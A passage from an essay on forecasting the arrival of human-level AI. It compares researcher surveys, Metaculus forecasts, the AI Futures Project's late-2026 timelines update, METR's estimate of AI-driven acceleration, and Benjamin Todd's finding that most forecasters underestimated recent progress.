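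Definitions can change a date more than the shortcut assumption does. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is more than twice the 29 years between the dates produced by the most and least optimistic values of s in the model above. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but they found that a question's wording could move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same.

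Metaculus users expect earlier dates. In late July 2026, they forecast August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues report that such forecasts had shortened from about fifty years to about five by 2025, even for questions that also require some skill in robotics. The questions allow any route, but a change this large and recent must come mainly from progress in deep learning, because emulation has had no comparable breakthrough.

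The AI Futures Project explicitly bases its forecast on current AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) estimates the dates of two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is well above human-level machine intelligence. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and their probabilities for a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

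Their main reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Assuming that AI speeds up its own development is a stronger assumption than a high value of s, because it means that h rises as the machines improve and help to search for their successors. The simple model keeps h constant.

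Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November. When they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the AI researcher became February 2027. Such a surprising result may mean that progress is exceptionally fast, or that the model is wrong and its few remaining runs are a poor guide. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They acknowledge that one of these, which uses the companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff, may be too optimistic.

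Others who follow the same evidence are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam compares the forecasts with OpenAI's records of its own research. He finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied.

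Recent forecasters have more often expected too little progress than too much. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checks predictions from the previous 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. He also notes that most people were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output yet. Predictions about tests and revenue are easier to score than predictions about human-level intelligence, so his results give more reason to distrust slow forecasts of benchmark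 progress than slow forecasts of AGI.

MIRI proposed two conditions for predicting AI from a trend. Progress on the measure must be predictable, and a certain level of performance must reliably imply human-level intelligence. Chess met only the first condition. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs and came very close to the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but this didn't help anyone predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. The automation of AI research is harder to measure than chess, and its trend is much shorter, but it comes closer to meeting the second condition. This is because an AI that could replace a company's researchers would already do a wide range of intellectual work, and could help find whatever insights were still missing.
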